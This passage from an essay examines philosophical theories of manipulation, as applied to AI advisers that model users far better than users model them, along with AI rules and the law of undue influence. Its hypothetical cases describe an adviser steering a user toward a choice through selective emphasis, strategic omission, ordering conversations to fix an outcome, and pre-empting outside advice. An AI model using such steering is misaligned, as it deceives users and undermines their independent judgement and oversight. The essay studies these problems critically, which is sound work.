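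People often disagree about what is relevant or which emotion is fitting, so Noggle has to decide whose ideals count. He chooses those of the person doing the influencing. This makes manipulation resemble lying, since a liar asserts what he himself believes to be false. It also means a racist who stirs up racial fear doesn't act manipulatively if he thinks the fear is appropriate.

Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, thinks that Noggle's definition excludes too many manipulators. He imagines a racist school principal who speaks condescendingly to a student to frighten her and stop her thinking clearly, because he believes that someone from her group ought to be submissive. He also imagines Egon, who thinks other people are in their ideal state whenever they serve his interests. Egon lies, threatens and plays on people's feelings, but by this definition he can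 never manipulate anyone for his own benefit, because he never moves anyone away from what he considers ideal. An adviser could resemble Egon without being a human egoist. If it considered a client well advised whenever she kept coming back, then by Noggle's definition it couldn't manipulate her by making her come back.

One obvious way to repair the view is to use the ideals of the person being influenced. As Werner explains, Noggle rejects this because an influencer who didn't know those ideals could never know whether he was manipulating anyone. That is a good objection when one stranger advises another, but it is much weaker when the adviser can model the woman far better than she can model the adviser, and knows what she considers relevant.

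On Noggle's definition as it stands, the 81 per cent answer is manipulative if the adviser thinks the promotions deserve less weight than she will give them, but not if it sincerely thinks they deserve that weight. The comparison isn't manipulative from either adviser, provided each considers it a fair picture of the two jobs. The woman's ability makes no difference, because an attempt is enough for manipulation and the gap affects only whether the attempt succeeds.

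### Carelessness about reasons

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk argues that theorists have focused too much on what manipulators intend and too little on what they fail to care about. One of his examples is a politician who gives voters good arguments for protecting the environment and wins office, though she doesn't care about the environment. Another is a school cafeteria manager who puts healthy food where pupils are most likely to take it. Neither is trying to give anyone a false belief or a misplaced emotion, so Noggle's definition seems to miss both. Klenk thinks both manipulate, because they chose their methods for being effective and not for helping people see their reasons.

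Klenk calls this negligence and proposes a test for it. An influencer is manipulating if he would have used the same method even if it had not revealed reasons to the person, whereas a persuader would have chosen a different one. Klenk compares manipulators with bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, who don't care whether what they assert is true. An influencer can pass the test without caring about the person's wider aims. Someone who puts up a poster listing the real benefits of a new medicine isn't manipulating passers-by, even if he has no interest in their lives.

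This test distinguishes the two advisers even when they send the same words. If the comparison had not improved the woman's understanding, the clear adviser would have replaced it, while the steering adviser would have kept it as long as she was still likely to leave and nobody was likely to question it. Klenk's account therefore comes closest to the intuition that the selection rule matters.

One problem with Klenk's view is that it counts a great deal of family life as manipulation, because lovers and parents often influence each other or their children without trying to reveal reasons. Klenk accepts this, adding that such manipulation is often not wrong and becomes harder to justify as children grow up. A second problem is his further condition that the chosen method would in fact reveal reasons. If breaking that condition is enough for manipulation, then an honest adviser who explains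 something badly is a manipulator. That seems wrong, and it is hard to reconcile with Klenk's remark that someone who cares about the process doesn't seem manipulative.

The capability gap matters here too, because advice that reveals a reason to one person may not reveal it to another. By "revealing reasons" Klenk means making it more likely that a person will act well because she recognises her reasons. A page of debt ratios might do that for an accountant but not for a potter. If the woman can't understand the adviser's best reasons for its recommendation, the adviser can't reveal them to her, however much it cares. It can only look for other good reasons that she can follow, or say openly that it is asking for her trust.

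### Pressure

Some theorists treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as the pressure on a patient who takes a drug to stay on good terms with the physician. Klenk's example is Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he made or he will hurt himself. Carola eats because of this threat, and she isn't confused about the food or about Mark.

Iago puts no such pressure on Othello, so pressure can't be necessary for manipulation. Most theorists who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation. Joel Rudinow, in one of the earliest philosophical analyses, defined manipulation as influencing people by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness, and meant the second part to cover pressure. This two-part definition covers more examples, but it doesn't explain what the parts have in common. In a book published in 2025, Noggle suggests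 that both involve mistakes. On his view, trickery gives someone a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure gets her to act against her better judgement. It isn't obvious that Carola acts against hers, since her husband is threatening to hurt himself and eating the lunch may be the most sensible thing she can do.

None of the four answers in the job case puts pressure on the woman, so on this account neither adviser manipulates her. Intelligence matters little for applying pressure, since even a four-year-old can wear down a parent by persisting. Knowledge of the particular person matters more, because someone who knows that the woman can't bear to disappoint people can pressure her just by sounding disappointed.

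### Good reasons that still wrong the listener

The accounts differ most on the steering adviser's comparison, which is manipulative by Klenk's test but not by Noggle's definition. The philosopher Anne Barnhill suggests that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than finding the feature of an influence that provoked the complaint and asking whether influence with that feature is objectionable. Even influence that is plainly rational persuasion can have some objectionable features.

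Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, define rational persuasion strictly so that nobody can dismiss their examples as something else. You rationally persuade someone to adopt an attitude if you bring her to adopt it only by giving her reasons, she adopts it because she recognises those reasons, and you intend all of this. The reasons must be real and stated explicitly. Mitchell and Douglas argue that even this kind of persuasion can have any of five features that can make influence wrong: interfering with autonomy, inducing a mistake, treating the person as less than an equal, causing harm, or coming from someone who lacks the standing to exert it.

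Mitchell and Douglas's first example, adapted from Claudia Mills, is a politician who talks about jobs in a conservative town and doesn't mention his support for gay rights. He tells a gay and lesbian group about that support, but not about his plan to cut government money for AIDS research. Mills finds this acceptable, because no speaker can cover everything and it makes sense to focus on what the audience cares about most. Mitchell and Douglas reply that, to avoid losing votes, he leaves out things his audiences care about just as much. Each audience gets only true and relevant reasons, but may form a mistaken picture of him. The steering adviser can do the same to the woman by choosing the reasons that will get her to leave.

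A person can also create a false belief using only true statements. Daphne knows that the corner shop is closed but wants Charles to think it is open. She truthfully tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that the sign in the window gives the same hours, and that none of the customers he has met today mentioned a closure. Charles concludes that the shop is open.

Whether an adviser has the standing to give advice is a separate question. Mitchell and Douglas describe Bertha, who has just found out that she is pregnant and hasn't decided what to do. Alice, an acquaintance, gives her excellent arguments for one option before Bertha has had time to think or has asked for anyone's opinion. Alice may wrong her even if the arguments are sound. The woman in the job case did ask for advice, which gives her adviser a standing that Alice lacks. But an adviser may still go beyond what was asked.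 If the woman had asked only how long her notice period was, a well-reasoned argument for resigning would be an intrusion. Another argument for staying would also be an intrusion if she had already signed the new contract.

Leaving facts out is the temptation most likely to affect a well-meaning adviser. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice. She knows some facts about fetal development that Bob would take as evidence against her view, and she thinks he would be wrong to do so. She therefore doesn't mention them. Breakey calls this *rational manipulation* and gives five conditions for it:

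1. The persuader aims to convince the other person of something.
2. She sincerely believes that it is true and justified.
3. She knows of some accurate information that the other person might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves that information out because she fears that it will mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to do this.

The fifth condition explains why a barrister or a salesman can usually present one side without manipulating anyone. But expectations can be unclear. If your best friend sells cars, you might expect him to tell you about the gearbox, whatever he would tell other customers. Patients may expect a doctor to mention anything they would find relevant, even if the doctor thinks it medically unimportant.

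Breakey argues that Anna wrongs Bob in three ways. He hasn't consented to a selective discussion, she substitutes her reasoning for his, and she weakens his control over what he later decides. Her method also works only if he doesn't know about it. Anna could answer that Bob ends up with a true belief. Breakey replies that the belief is fragile, because Bob may come across the missing facts later, and that Anna may be wrong about what is true.

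Suppose an adviser sincerely believes that the woman should take the new job, and knows that she overestimates risk when she is tired. It leaves out the new firm's debts, which it considers manageable, because it predicts that they will frighten her. If she expects a frank answer, the adviser meets all five of Breakey's conditions. Under Noggle's definition it may not have acted manipulatively, because it was trying to keep her fear at a level it thought proportionate. Breakey's view is more convincing here, because she asked for help with a decision about her own life and can reasonably want to know about the debts even if the adviser is right about them.

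The gap makes this problem worse. Anna can only guess which facts will mislead Bob, but an adviser with a large modelling asymmetry knows which ones will mislead the woman, and so has many more occasions to leave something out for her own good. Breakey excuses speakers who omit a point for lack of time or space, but that excuse is weaker in a long conversation. He doesn't object to putting the strongest points first, so the 81 per cent answer, which does mention the debts, would be rational manipulation only if the adviser had mentioned them at the end to stop her noticing them.

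### Machines without intentions

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires an intention, and Noggle holds that it requires an attempt to move someone away from the manipulator's own ideals. If a machine has no intentions or ideals, it can't manipulate anyone in either sense, however its words affect people. Its designers might still use it to manipulate, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that an autonomous system may come to act in ways its designers neither intended nor foresaw.

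The other accounts more easily allow for unintended manipulation. A subliminal message would bypass people's reasoning whether or not anyone meant it to, although the view that Gorin attacks usually includes an intention to bypass or subvert that reasoning. A chatbot that told users who were leaving how lonely it would be without them would put pressure on them even if it felt nothing. Some definitions of manipulative pressure would exclude this case because they require the influencer to apply the pressure deliberately.

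Human cases suggest that manipulation requires only a minimal intention. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make them feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them even though she doesn't consciously intend to. Baron argues that manipulation requires only the aim of getting someone to do what one wants, together with recklessness about how one does it, and that the manipulator may be unaware of the aim. A machine that selects messages for their effect on people could have something close to this aim and recklessness.

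Klenk's account fits machines best because it defines manipulation by a lack of concern for people's reasons, not by a plan. An experimenter could test for this by varying which of the available answers help a person see her reasons and observing whether the system's choice follows. Klenk suggests using causal models for such tests. But a lack of concern can't be enough, because a program that produced sentences at random would lack it too, and it would be odd to say that it manipulated its readers. The system must also select what it sends for its effect on what people do, as the steering adviser does, whether or not it has a mind.

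The remaining dispute is partly about blame. The philosopher Sven Nyholm prefers to call such influences "manipulation-like", which avoids attributing culpable intent to software.

### What current rules test

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems based on both their techniques and their effects. To be banned, a system must use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, with the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and significant harm must result or be reasonably likely. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission accepts that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone having intended it to, and places lawful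 persuasion outside the ban.

The steering adviser's comparison would probably be lawful, because it doesn't impair the woman's ability to decide. The 81 per cent answer could break the rule if it counted as a manipulative technique and the new firm's debts threatened to leave her out of work. If the move merely disappointed her, significant harm would be hard to show.

Advice can break Anthropic's rule against manipulation without harming anyone. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, the company tells Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, good arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest. Claude must not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's rational agency. The rule mainly concerns how Claude influences people, and it combines the bypassing account with something like Noggle's standard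 for emotions. Anthropic adds that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong, which resembles Breakey's complaint about Anna. Anthropic also expects questions about manipulation to become more pressing as AI systems gain intellectual advantages over people.

OpenAI puts more weight on the adviser's aim. The 2025 editions of its Model Spec forbid its models to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Examples of steering include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis. An adviser that had its own reasons for wanting the woman to leave would break this rule even by sending her the comparison. The adviser that hid the debts for her sake is a harder case, because it concealed relevant facts but could claim that the agenda was hers.

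Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act makes the person's own condition relevant by banning systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It does not list being far less capable than one's adviser. The Act gives living in extreme poverty as an example of a relevant situation, so a recent scare over money probably wouldn't be enough. The system must again distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

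## The view that the test is what the person would endorse

The woman in the job case can't see why her adviser chose its answer, but she may care more about what the answer leads her to believe or choose. According to the *endorsement test*, influence is legitimate if the person would approve of it when suitably informed and reflective. Advice is manipulative if it moves her away from what she would believe or choose under those conditions. The same words to the same woman therefore always get the same verdict, whereas accounts based on the adviser's conduct can judge the clear adviser and the steering adviser differently even when both send her the item-by-item comparison.

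### Semi-ideal conditions

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (2024), the philosopher Christian Tarsney develops a version of this test for AI. He calls a statement deceptive if it tends to move the listener's view of some question away from the view she would endorse in what he calls "semi-ideal" conditions, and manipulative if it tends to move her choices away from those she would endorse in the same conditions. Because both definitions refer only to effects on the listener, they apply even to a system that has no intentions.

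A person is in semi-ideal conditions if she has received all the relevant information available to humanity, such as what is on the public internet, and has had enough time to think, given how hard the question is. For the woman, that might mean both firms' published accounts, pay surveys and former employees' reviews, and a few weeks to consider them.

These conditions are deliberately modest. She gets only public information and limited time, and Tarsney doesn't assume that she draws the right conclusions from what she reads or even that she reasons well. He wants conditions that researchers could create, at least approximately, to find out what people would think. Nobody can observe what a perfectly rational version of her would choose, so whoever built or regulated the AI would have to decide that for her.

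Tarsney rejects objective standards for a similar reason. An AI designed to make people believe what the evidence supports might hide a vaccine's side effects from anyone likely to overreact to them. The adviser does much the same when it hides the new firm's debts because they would frighten the woman. If she would still be frightened after weeks with all the documents, and would endorse staying, the adviser manipulates her by hiding the debts to get her to leave, however unreasonable her fear is.

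By "endorse", Tarsney means that the person, judging from the better situation, would consider the belief or choice appropriate for her actual situation. What she would do in the better situation can be different. With all the accounts already in front of her, she would have no reason to request them, but she might well think that her actual self should request them before resigning.

For beliefs, Tarsney measures distance with probabilities. Suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the new firm will fail within two years, and would put it at 35 per cent under semi-ideal conditions. An answer that moves her estimate to either 10 or 60 per cent is deceptive, because it leaves her 25 points from the semi-ideal estimate instead of 15. For choices, advice is manipulative if, from the semi-ideal standpoint, she would regard what it tends to make her do as worse than what she would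 do if the adviser said nothing.

This view has odd results in the job case. If the adviser said nothing, she would have a 43 per cent chance of leaving, so she would probably stay. If she would endorse leaving, even the 81 per cent answer, which plays on her resentment about the promotions, isn't manipulative. If she would endorse staying, the clear adviser manipulates her with its honest comparison, because the comparison makes her more likely than not to leave.

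Tarsney could accept both results, because he is proposing a strict standard for AI output, not analysing the ordinary word. But the first result is hard to accept even as a standard. McKenna (2025), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, argues that a method of persuasion can be likely to produce a rational change of mind and still be impermissible. One of his examples of manipulation is a historian who claims to present the plain facts but selects those that flatter a favourite figure. If the figure deserved the praise, readers might reach the same view they would have reached in a good library, but they could still object to the historian's method.

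### Comparing the person with how she would have been

Max Harms's stopgap also takes the adviser's silence as its baseline. But Harms holds that the person should end up where silence would have left her, whereas Tarsney uses that outcome to judge whether she has moved in a good direction.

Suppose the new firm announced yesterday that it is closing the office where the woman would work, and she hasn't seen the news. She will resign if the adviser does nothing, but stay if it tells her. If we judge the adviser by how far it moves her decision from what she would have done without it, telling her is a serious fault, and the fault grows with the importance of the fact. Under Tarsney's test, telling her is good advice, because the announcement is public and she would take it into account under semi-ideal conditions.

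Harms's restriction to basic values avoids this result, and Byrnes added a note to *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* accepting that he might have overstated his complaint about plain facts. But the complaint is still partly right, because a plain fact can change basic values too. If the woman is deeply loyal to her current firm and learns that it covered up an accident, she may change her plans and also care less about loyalty. It would be strange to call the adviser manipulative for telling her.

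The baseline also includes whatever other people are doing to her. If a recruiter has spent a month flattering her into caring about status, an adviser that does nothing leaves that influence in place, while one that helps her see through the flattery moves her away from the baseline.

Byrnes considers replacing the do-nothing baseline with what the person would eventually conclude given infinite time and good circumstances for reflection. Advice would be counsel if it pushed her towards those conclusions and manipulation if it pushed her away. He thinks the idea is worth considering but doubts that reflection has a well-defined result. A person with infinite time might go mad, for example, and he asks how many people would end up with true beliefs. Tarsney's conditions avoid the problem of madness by giving her weeks instead of eternity, and they don't require her to arrive at the truth.

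### Why a wide gap can be harmless

Neither Tarsney's test nor Byrnes's alternative requires the person to match the adviser's ability. Tarsney admits that he trusts his navigation app so blindly that it could easily send him past particular billboards or restaurants. He can't check the route while driving, and the app knows far more about the traffic than he does. That gap does him no harm if the app sends him the way he would choose with the traffic data in front of him. But the app manipulates him if it uses the same advantage to add ten minutes to his drive so that he passes a billboard.

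The view that manipulation bypasses reason more readily counts such an app as manipulative, because Tarsney follows its directions without deliberating. He considers this a defect of the view, since an adviser might be so trustworthy that people sensibly act on its word at once. He thinks it matters more whether they end up with beliefs and choices they would endorse.

Tarsney does think the gap makes mistakes more harmful. People tolerate mild deception from one another, as when a car maker mentions its safety award but not a rival's more credible one. They can do so partly because their abilities are roughly equal, which limits how far they can exploit each other by subtle means. An AI with much greater ability might do a lot of damage by the same means, so he wants to hold it to a stricter standard.

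His definition has a problem, however, when the adviser is right about something the person would never accept. Suppose the adviser works out from the new firm's public accounts that it will collapse within a year. The reasoning is sound but very hard to follow. Under semi-ideal conditions the woman would see the accounts, miss the pattern and judge the firm safe. If she takes the adviser's word that the firm will collapse, she moves away from the belief she would endorse. Under his definition, the adviser has therefore deceived her, even though the adviser told her the truth.

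The adviser could publish its analysis, which would make it part of the available information. But the definition would still count the warning as deceptive unless she could follow the analysis, or came to trust it after seeing the adviser's record on other firms. Tarsney could drop the assumption that she may reason badly, but then somebody would have to decide what good reasoning would lead her to believe, which is the paternalism he wants to avoid. So the test permits a wide capability gap most easily when the adviser's advantage is speed, patience or knowledge of public facts, and less easily when the adviser can see what she couldn't recognise even with help.

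### Approval that the advice itself produces

Suppose the steering adviser gets the woman to leave, then spends a year pointing out every sign that she chose well. She is now delighted with her decision and with the adviser. If her approval made the influence legitimate, an adviser good enough at producing approval could legitimise almost anything. Byrnes similarly argues that a brainwashed person would by definition be happy about it afterwards, so he thinks the judgement should ideally come beforehand.

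Tarsney's test depends on what she would endorse with full information and time to think, not on hindsight, so her later delight isn't evidence of that. This is a good reply for a single conversation. It is weaker if she has been talking to the adviser for years and it has gradually changed what she cares about, because the adviser has then partly shaped the woman who considers all the documents. Tarsney doesn't specify which version of her should do the reflecting.

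The obvious fix is to ask whether the woman would have endorsed the change before the advice began. But people often change in ways they couldn't have appreciated in advance, so this test might block good changes as well as bad ones. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests asking which changes she regards as *legitimate*. Many people don't want to try heroin, even though they expect that they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change in their preferences as legitimate. But they usually trust the opinions they will hold after learning more. The commenter admits that what makes a change legitimate is still a big question.

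Another commenter describes a more promising repair, based on his tentative understanding of a proposal from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit. An AI would take an action only if the person's possible future selves approved of it on the whole, including those who would exist if the AI had acted differently. For example, an advertisement might be so persuasive that anyone who saw it would want a world full of paperclips. The future selves who saw it would be pleased. But most future selves would never have seen it, and almost all of them would hate it once they learned what it leads to, so the AI wouldn't show it.

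In the job case, the versions of the woman who received one of the other three answers, or none, would also judge the year of reassurance. The adviser could still manufacture approval in one version of her, but that approval would no longer be decisive. The repair fails if the adviser would have changed her values in much the same way whatever it told her about the job, because every version would then approve for the same bad reason.

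### Two choices a person would endorse

Peter, a hydrologist, has two small daughters and an offer to run a dam project abroad for three years. His family can't go with him. He is torn, and after reflection he would endorse either choice, depending on what he thought about first. If he started with the work, he would come to see the three years as a sacrifice his daughters would understand, but if he started with his daughters, he would come to see the dam as something another engineer could build.

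The second commenter on Byrnes's post has a simple model of this, in which an AI decides which experiences a person has and in what order, and later experiences have less effect than earlier ones. Suppose Peter's view runs from −1 (certain to stay) to +1 (certain to go) and starts at 0. The adviser plans six conversations with him, three that favour the dam and three that favour his family. The first moves him by 1/2, the second by 1/4, and so on down to 1/64. The same six conversations leave him at about +0.77 if the three about the dam come first, and at about −0.77 if the three about his family do.

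Semi-ideal conditions specify what information Peter has and how long he gets to think, but not the order in which he gets the information. An adviser that can foresee which choice each order would lead to can therefore pick the one it prefers, and Peter will sincerely endorse that choice afterwards. Tarsney argues that it is generally easier to lead people towards the views they would hold under semi-ideal conditions than away from them, because a misleading adviser has to work against their natural tendencies and keep its falsehoods consistent. This doesn't protect Peter, because both choices suit his tendencies and the adviser can lead him to either without telling a falsehood.

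A defender of the test could reply that this does Peter no harm. One reader of Byrnes's post makes a similar argument about an AI that likes pink ponies. If the AI is honest about its methods when asked and still persuades someone to choose a future full of ponies, that future is probably one of many the person would have liked. Peter, too, would end up with a life he could endorse. But by the same reasoning, Peter would have no complaint if the dam company paid the adviser to put the conversations about the dam first.

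Averaging over the possible orders is better. If every order of the six conversations is equally likely, the shifts cancel out and Peter's average position is 0, where he began. The views of his possible future selves therefore don't justify the adviser in moving him in either direction. The adviser could tell him that he would probably stand by either choice and that the order of the conversations is likely to matter, and then let him decide what to discuss first.

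The average depends on how much weight each path gets, as the commenter acknowledges. Suppose one experience, such as a year at home with his daughters, would push Peter strongly towards staying, and nothing comparable would push him towards the dam. If the paths with and without that year get equal weight, the average moves half as far as the year would move him, but it hardly moves if the path with the year is given little weight as unlikely. Whoever sets the weights is partly deciding how much family life should matter to Peter.

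### Who can say what the person would endorse

The woman asked for advice because she didn't have weeks to read everything about two firms. She therefore doesn't know what she would endorse if she had read it, but an adviser that models her well enough may know. If everyone has to take the adviser's word for it, the adviser decides whether its own advice passes the test.

Tarsney discusses a suggestion by Owain Evans and colleagues that users ask an AI whether they would change their minds after researching a topic for a day. He thinks this is useful but not enough, because a capable AI could discourage people from asking, or mislead them without stating an outright falsehood.

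The best reply is to measure what people endorse without relying on the adviser. Researchers could record what a group of people believe or choose before and after hearing from the adviser, and then what they endorse after being in conditions close to semi-ideal. The adviser fails if it regularly moves people away from what they endorse at that last stage. Tarsney estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours of work for a single model, and developers can produce new variants cheaply, so he doesn't think it could be done at scale. He proposes using a limited number of such studies to train separate *defensive systems*, which would add missing context to what other AIs tell people. He would also require AI-generated content to identify the model and the prompt that produced it.

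Such checks would suit questions on which informed people mostly agree, such as whether a loan is a bad deal. They would help Peter less, because a finding that the adviser rarely misleads hydrologists wouldn't show what he himself would endorse. He could take a month off to think it through, but only once. If he ended the month content to go, he would know that he endorsed going. But a different first week might have left him just as content to stay, and he would know that only if the adviser, or something else that could model him equally well, told him.

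## How the law of undue influence treats unequal relationships

Judges often can't find out what a person would have chosen without someone else's influence. In *Allcard v Skinner* (English Court of Appeal, 1887), a woman had joined a religious sisterhood, taken vows of poverty and obedience, and given her property to its head. She later left and sued to get the property back. Nobody had told her that the vows had no legal force. Lord Justice Lindley wrote that if someone independent had explained this to her, "it is impossible to say what she might or might not have done". The England and Wales Court of Appeal quoted this passage in *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (2002).

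The law of undue influence lets judges decide cases between unequal parties without deciding whether the gap between them turns ordinary advice into manipulation. Judges examine how the person came to make a gift or sign a contract, and in some relationships they require the stronger party to prove that the weaker one chose freely. In Allcard v Skinner (1887), Miss Allcard tried to recover property she had given to the head of her religious sisterhood, and she lost only because she had waited too long to sue.

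The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, restated the doctrine in *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge* (2001). In each of the eight appeals before it, a wife had offered her share of the family home as security for the debts of her husband or his company. Lord Nicholls, whose opinion all the judges supported, accepted that people constantly try to influence one another. Influence becomes undue when the consent it produces "ought not fairly to be treated as the expression of a person's free will". He thought it impossible to be more precise, because people acquire and use influence in too many ways.

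### Pressure that a person can see

Lawyers call overt pressure, such as unlawful threats, *actual undue influence*. The person complaining must prove that somebody influenced her and that the gift or contract resulted from that influence. The two people need not have had an earlier relationship.

The High Court of Australia held in *Thorne v. Kennedy* (2017), however, that the pressure need not be unlawful. Ms Thorne, an Eastern European woman of 36 with no substantial assets, had moved to Australia to marry Mr Kennedy, a 67-year-old property developer worth at least 18 million Australian dollars. Ten days before the wedding, with her parents and sister already in the country, she learned the terms of the prenuptial agreement he wanted. She would get nothing if they separated within three years, and 50,000 dollars if they separated later without children. He told her there would be no wedding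 unless she signed. An independent solicitor advised her not to sign, and Ms Thorne understood her to mean that it was the worst agreement the solicitor had ever seen. She signed it anyway, four days before the wedding.

The trial judge found that Ms Thorne believed she had no choice. If the relationship ended, she would have no job, visa, home or community. A majority of the High Court agreed that this was undue influence. They asked how far she had been able to assess the alternatives and decide between them. A claimant need not prove that she became an automaton, but she must prove that another person's will left her capacity for judgement at least "markedly sub-standard", a phrase the court took from the legal scholars Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin.

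Mr Kennedy didn't hide the terms or the threat, so his influence wasn't manipulation by Susser and colleagues' definition. He also didn't need to understand Ms Thorne especially well, because she depended on him for everything.

### How the burden of proof shifts

In other cases nobody applies any pressure. Lord Nicholls described relationships in which one person tends to agree to whatever the other proposes, usually because she trusts him to look after her interests. He can betray that trust without trying to persuade her, so she may have no evidence of how he did it. The courts therefore let her rely on indirect evidence. She must prove that he had influence over her and that the transaction calls for explanation.

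In some relationships, the weaker party can establish influence just by showing that the relationship existed. The House of Lords listed parent and child, guardian and ward, trustee and beneficiary, solicitor and client, and doctor and patient. The stronger party can't dispute having influence but can still deny abusing it. Marriage isn't on the list, because there is nothing strange about a wife giving her husband a large gift out of affection. Australian courts used to presume influence between engaged couples, but the High Court ended that presumption in *Thorne v Kennedy* because these couples now differ too much for judges to assume that one partner defers to the other.

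Anyone else has to prove that she placed trust and confidence in the other person, or that he gained some similar ascendancy over her. The High Court of Australia's *Johnson v. Buttress* (1936) gives an example of such proof. Mr Buttress, aged 67, couldn't read or write and had relied on his wife in practical matters. After she died he turned to one relative after another, making three wills in three months, and then to Mrs Johnson, a relative of his wife who had been kind to them both. In April 1931 she took him to her own solicitor, where he gave her his cottage. The cottage was almost all he owned, and he lived on the rent.

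The judges found that he had come to depend on her so fully that she had to justify the gift. She couldn't, so the court set it aside. Justice Dixon wrote that someone in her position must use that position only in the interest of the person who depends on her, a duty that resembles a fiduciary's duty of loyalty.

Mrs Johnson had influence because Mr Buttress relied on her, not because she was exceptionally clever. The English judge Lord Denning once proposed that courts give relief for inequality of bargaining power in general, but the House of Lords didn't adopt this as the basis of undue influence. So if a brilliant investor bought shares from a stranger who had never relied on him, he wouldn't have to prove that she sold freely merely because he was more able.

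A relationship of trust shifts the burden of proof only if the transaction is also hard to explain by ordinary motives such as friendship, charity or family affection. Lord Nicholls thought that without this requirement the law would be open to ridicule, because it would presume that a child who gave a parent a birthday present had been unduly influenced.

### A small present and a cheap house

Suppose a client gives her solicitor a £30 pen at Christmas, and the following year sells him her house, worth £500,000, for £200,000. He is in a position of influence on both occasions, and the gap between his knowledge of property law and hers is the same.

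Suppose a client gives her solicitor a pen and a house worth £300,000. Ordinary gratitude explains the pen, so if she wants it back, she has to prove that he actually abused his position, perhaps by hinting that he would neglect her case. But people don't normally give their solicitors houses, so a judge can infer that he took advantage of her unless he produces evidence to the contrary. The more a transaction harms the weaker party, the stronger the other party's explanation has to be.

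He might show that she needed the money within a week, that no other buyer would pay more that quickly, and that another solicitor had explained the loss to her. If he had paid the full £500,000, the sale would probably need no explanation. She could still challenge it, because the House of Lords doesn't require a claimant to show a loss, but she would have to prove the abuse herself.

This approach to inequality differs from the argument that prediction turns every answer into manipulation. The solicitor's superior knowledge and his client's trust are reasons to examine what he gains from her, but they don't make everything he does for her improper. She can ask him about a lease or a boundary every week for ten years, and no judge will presume that he wronged her by answering.

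### Understanding without independence

To rebut the presumption, the stronger party must show that the weaker one acted freely and knew what she was doing. The most obvious way is to prove that an independent and qualified person explained the transaction to her beforehand. Courts don't always require this, but it is hard to succeed without it.

Dennis Pritler, a retired teacher in poor health, became friends with his neighbour Susan Osborn after she found him in distress outside a supermarket. She shopped for him, visited him in hospital and cooked his meals. Over about a year he talked several times about giving her his savings, and she never encouraged him. In 1999 he told her to cash in his investments and keep the money, which came to £297,005, nearly 92 per cent of his liquid assets. She was "flabbergasted" by the sum but never mentioned it to him.

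Mr Pritler died that November, and a cousin sued. The trial judge thought that Mrs Osborn was genuinely fond of him and that he had acted of his own free will. The England and Wales Court of Appeal still set the gift aside. Nobody had told him how much he was giving away, or that cashing in the investments would leave him owing nearly £50,000 in tax when he had only about £27,000 in cash. Mrs Osborn's counsel argued that her conduct was blameless. The court disagreed, because she had lied to the family's solicitors after his death, but it added that even blameless conduct would not have been a defence.

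Full information might not have saved the gift either. Lord Justice Ward quoted a textbook on equity that describes the problem as "not lack of understanding but lack of independence". An outside solicitor can usually explain a transaction in an afternoon, but may be unable to make the client independent, as Ms Thorne's solicitor found. Courts therefore treat outside advice as evidence, not proof, that someone chose freely, and weigh it with everything else.

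Estates Gazette, summarising the law for property lawyers, explains that an outside solicitor's normal task is to make sure the client understands the transaction, not to certify that it is wise or that nobody has improperly influenced her. A client who understands that a gift is foolish may still make it without the solicitor's approval, provided the wish is really hers.

This safeguard would be much weaker against the steering adviser in the job case. The adviser could predict what an outside solicitor would tell the woman and have answers ready before they met. The solicitor would have an hour with her, while the adviser might have talked with her for months. A second AI might be better able to counter the adviser, but then she would have to judge between two advisers she can't check.

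Justice Dixon set a demanding standard for the recipient of a large gift. The giver must be able to judge freely, with "information as full as that of the donee" (the recipient). If that information had to include everything the recipient knows, even how the giver will respond to each possible explanation, an adviser that could predict her far better than she could predict it would never meet the standard. In practice, courts ask about facts that bear on the gift, such as its size, its effect on the giver and whether she can undo it. An adviser can give her those facts even if it can't make her as good at prediction as it is.

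### Gifts by will

Mr Pritler left no will, but if he had left Mrs Osborn the same £297,005 in one, English law would have required his cousin to prove undue influence. No presumption of undue influence applies to wills, however much the dead person relied on the beneficiary (Dutton and Brown, *Undue Influence In Focus*, 2025). The challenger has to prove coercion that overpowered the person's free will, and strong suggestions or emotional pressure may not be enough.

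The law may treat wills differently partly because people can change them. Mr Buttress made a will in Mrs Johnson's favour a month before he gave her the cottage, and the next year he made another in favour of his niece. He couldn't take back the cottage in the same way. People also lose nothing during their lives by leaving property in a will, and they usually leave it to those they trust most.

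But a will is also harder to investigate, because the person who made it is dead and can't explain it. In May 2025 the Law Commission, the body that recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, proposed a presumption of undue influence for wills as well. It would apply where someone in a position of influence receives a significant benefit that has no obvious explanation.

### Impaired judgement or exploitation

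Legal scholars disagree about what justifies a court in undoing the transaction. Birks and Chin argued in 1995 that the justification is the weaker party's impaired judgement, which results from her depending too heavily on someone else. On their view the stronger party need not have done anything wrong. Rick Bigwood argued in 1996 that the justification is the stronger party's exploitation of his influence. This resembles the disagreement about whether manipulation depends on what an adviser does or on what happens to the person advised.

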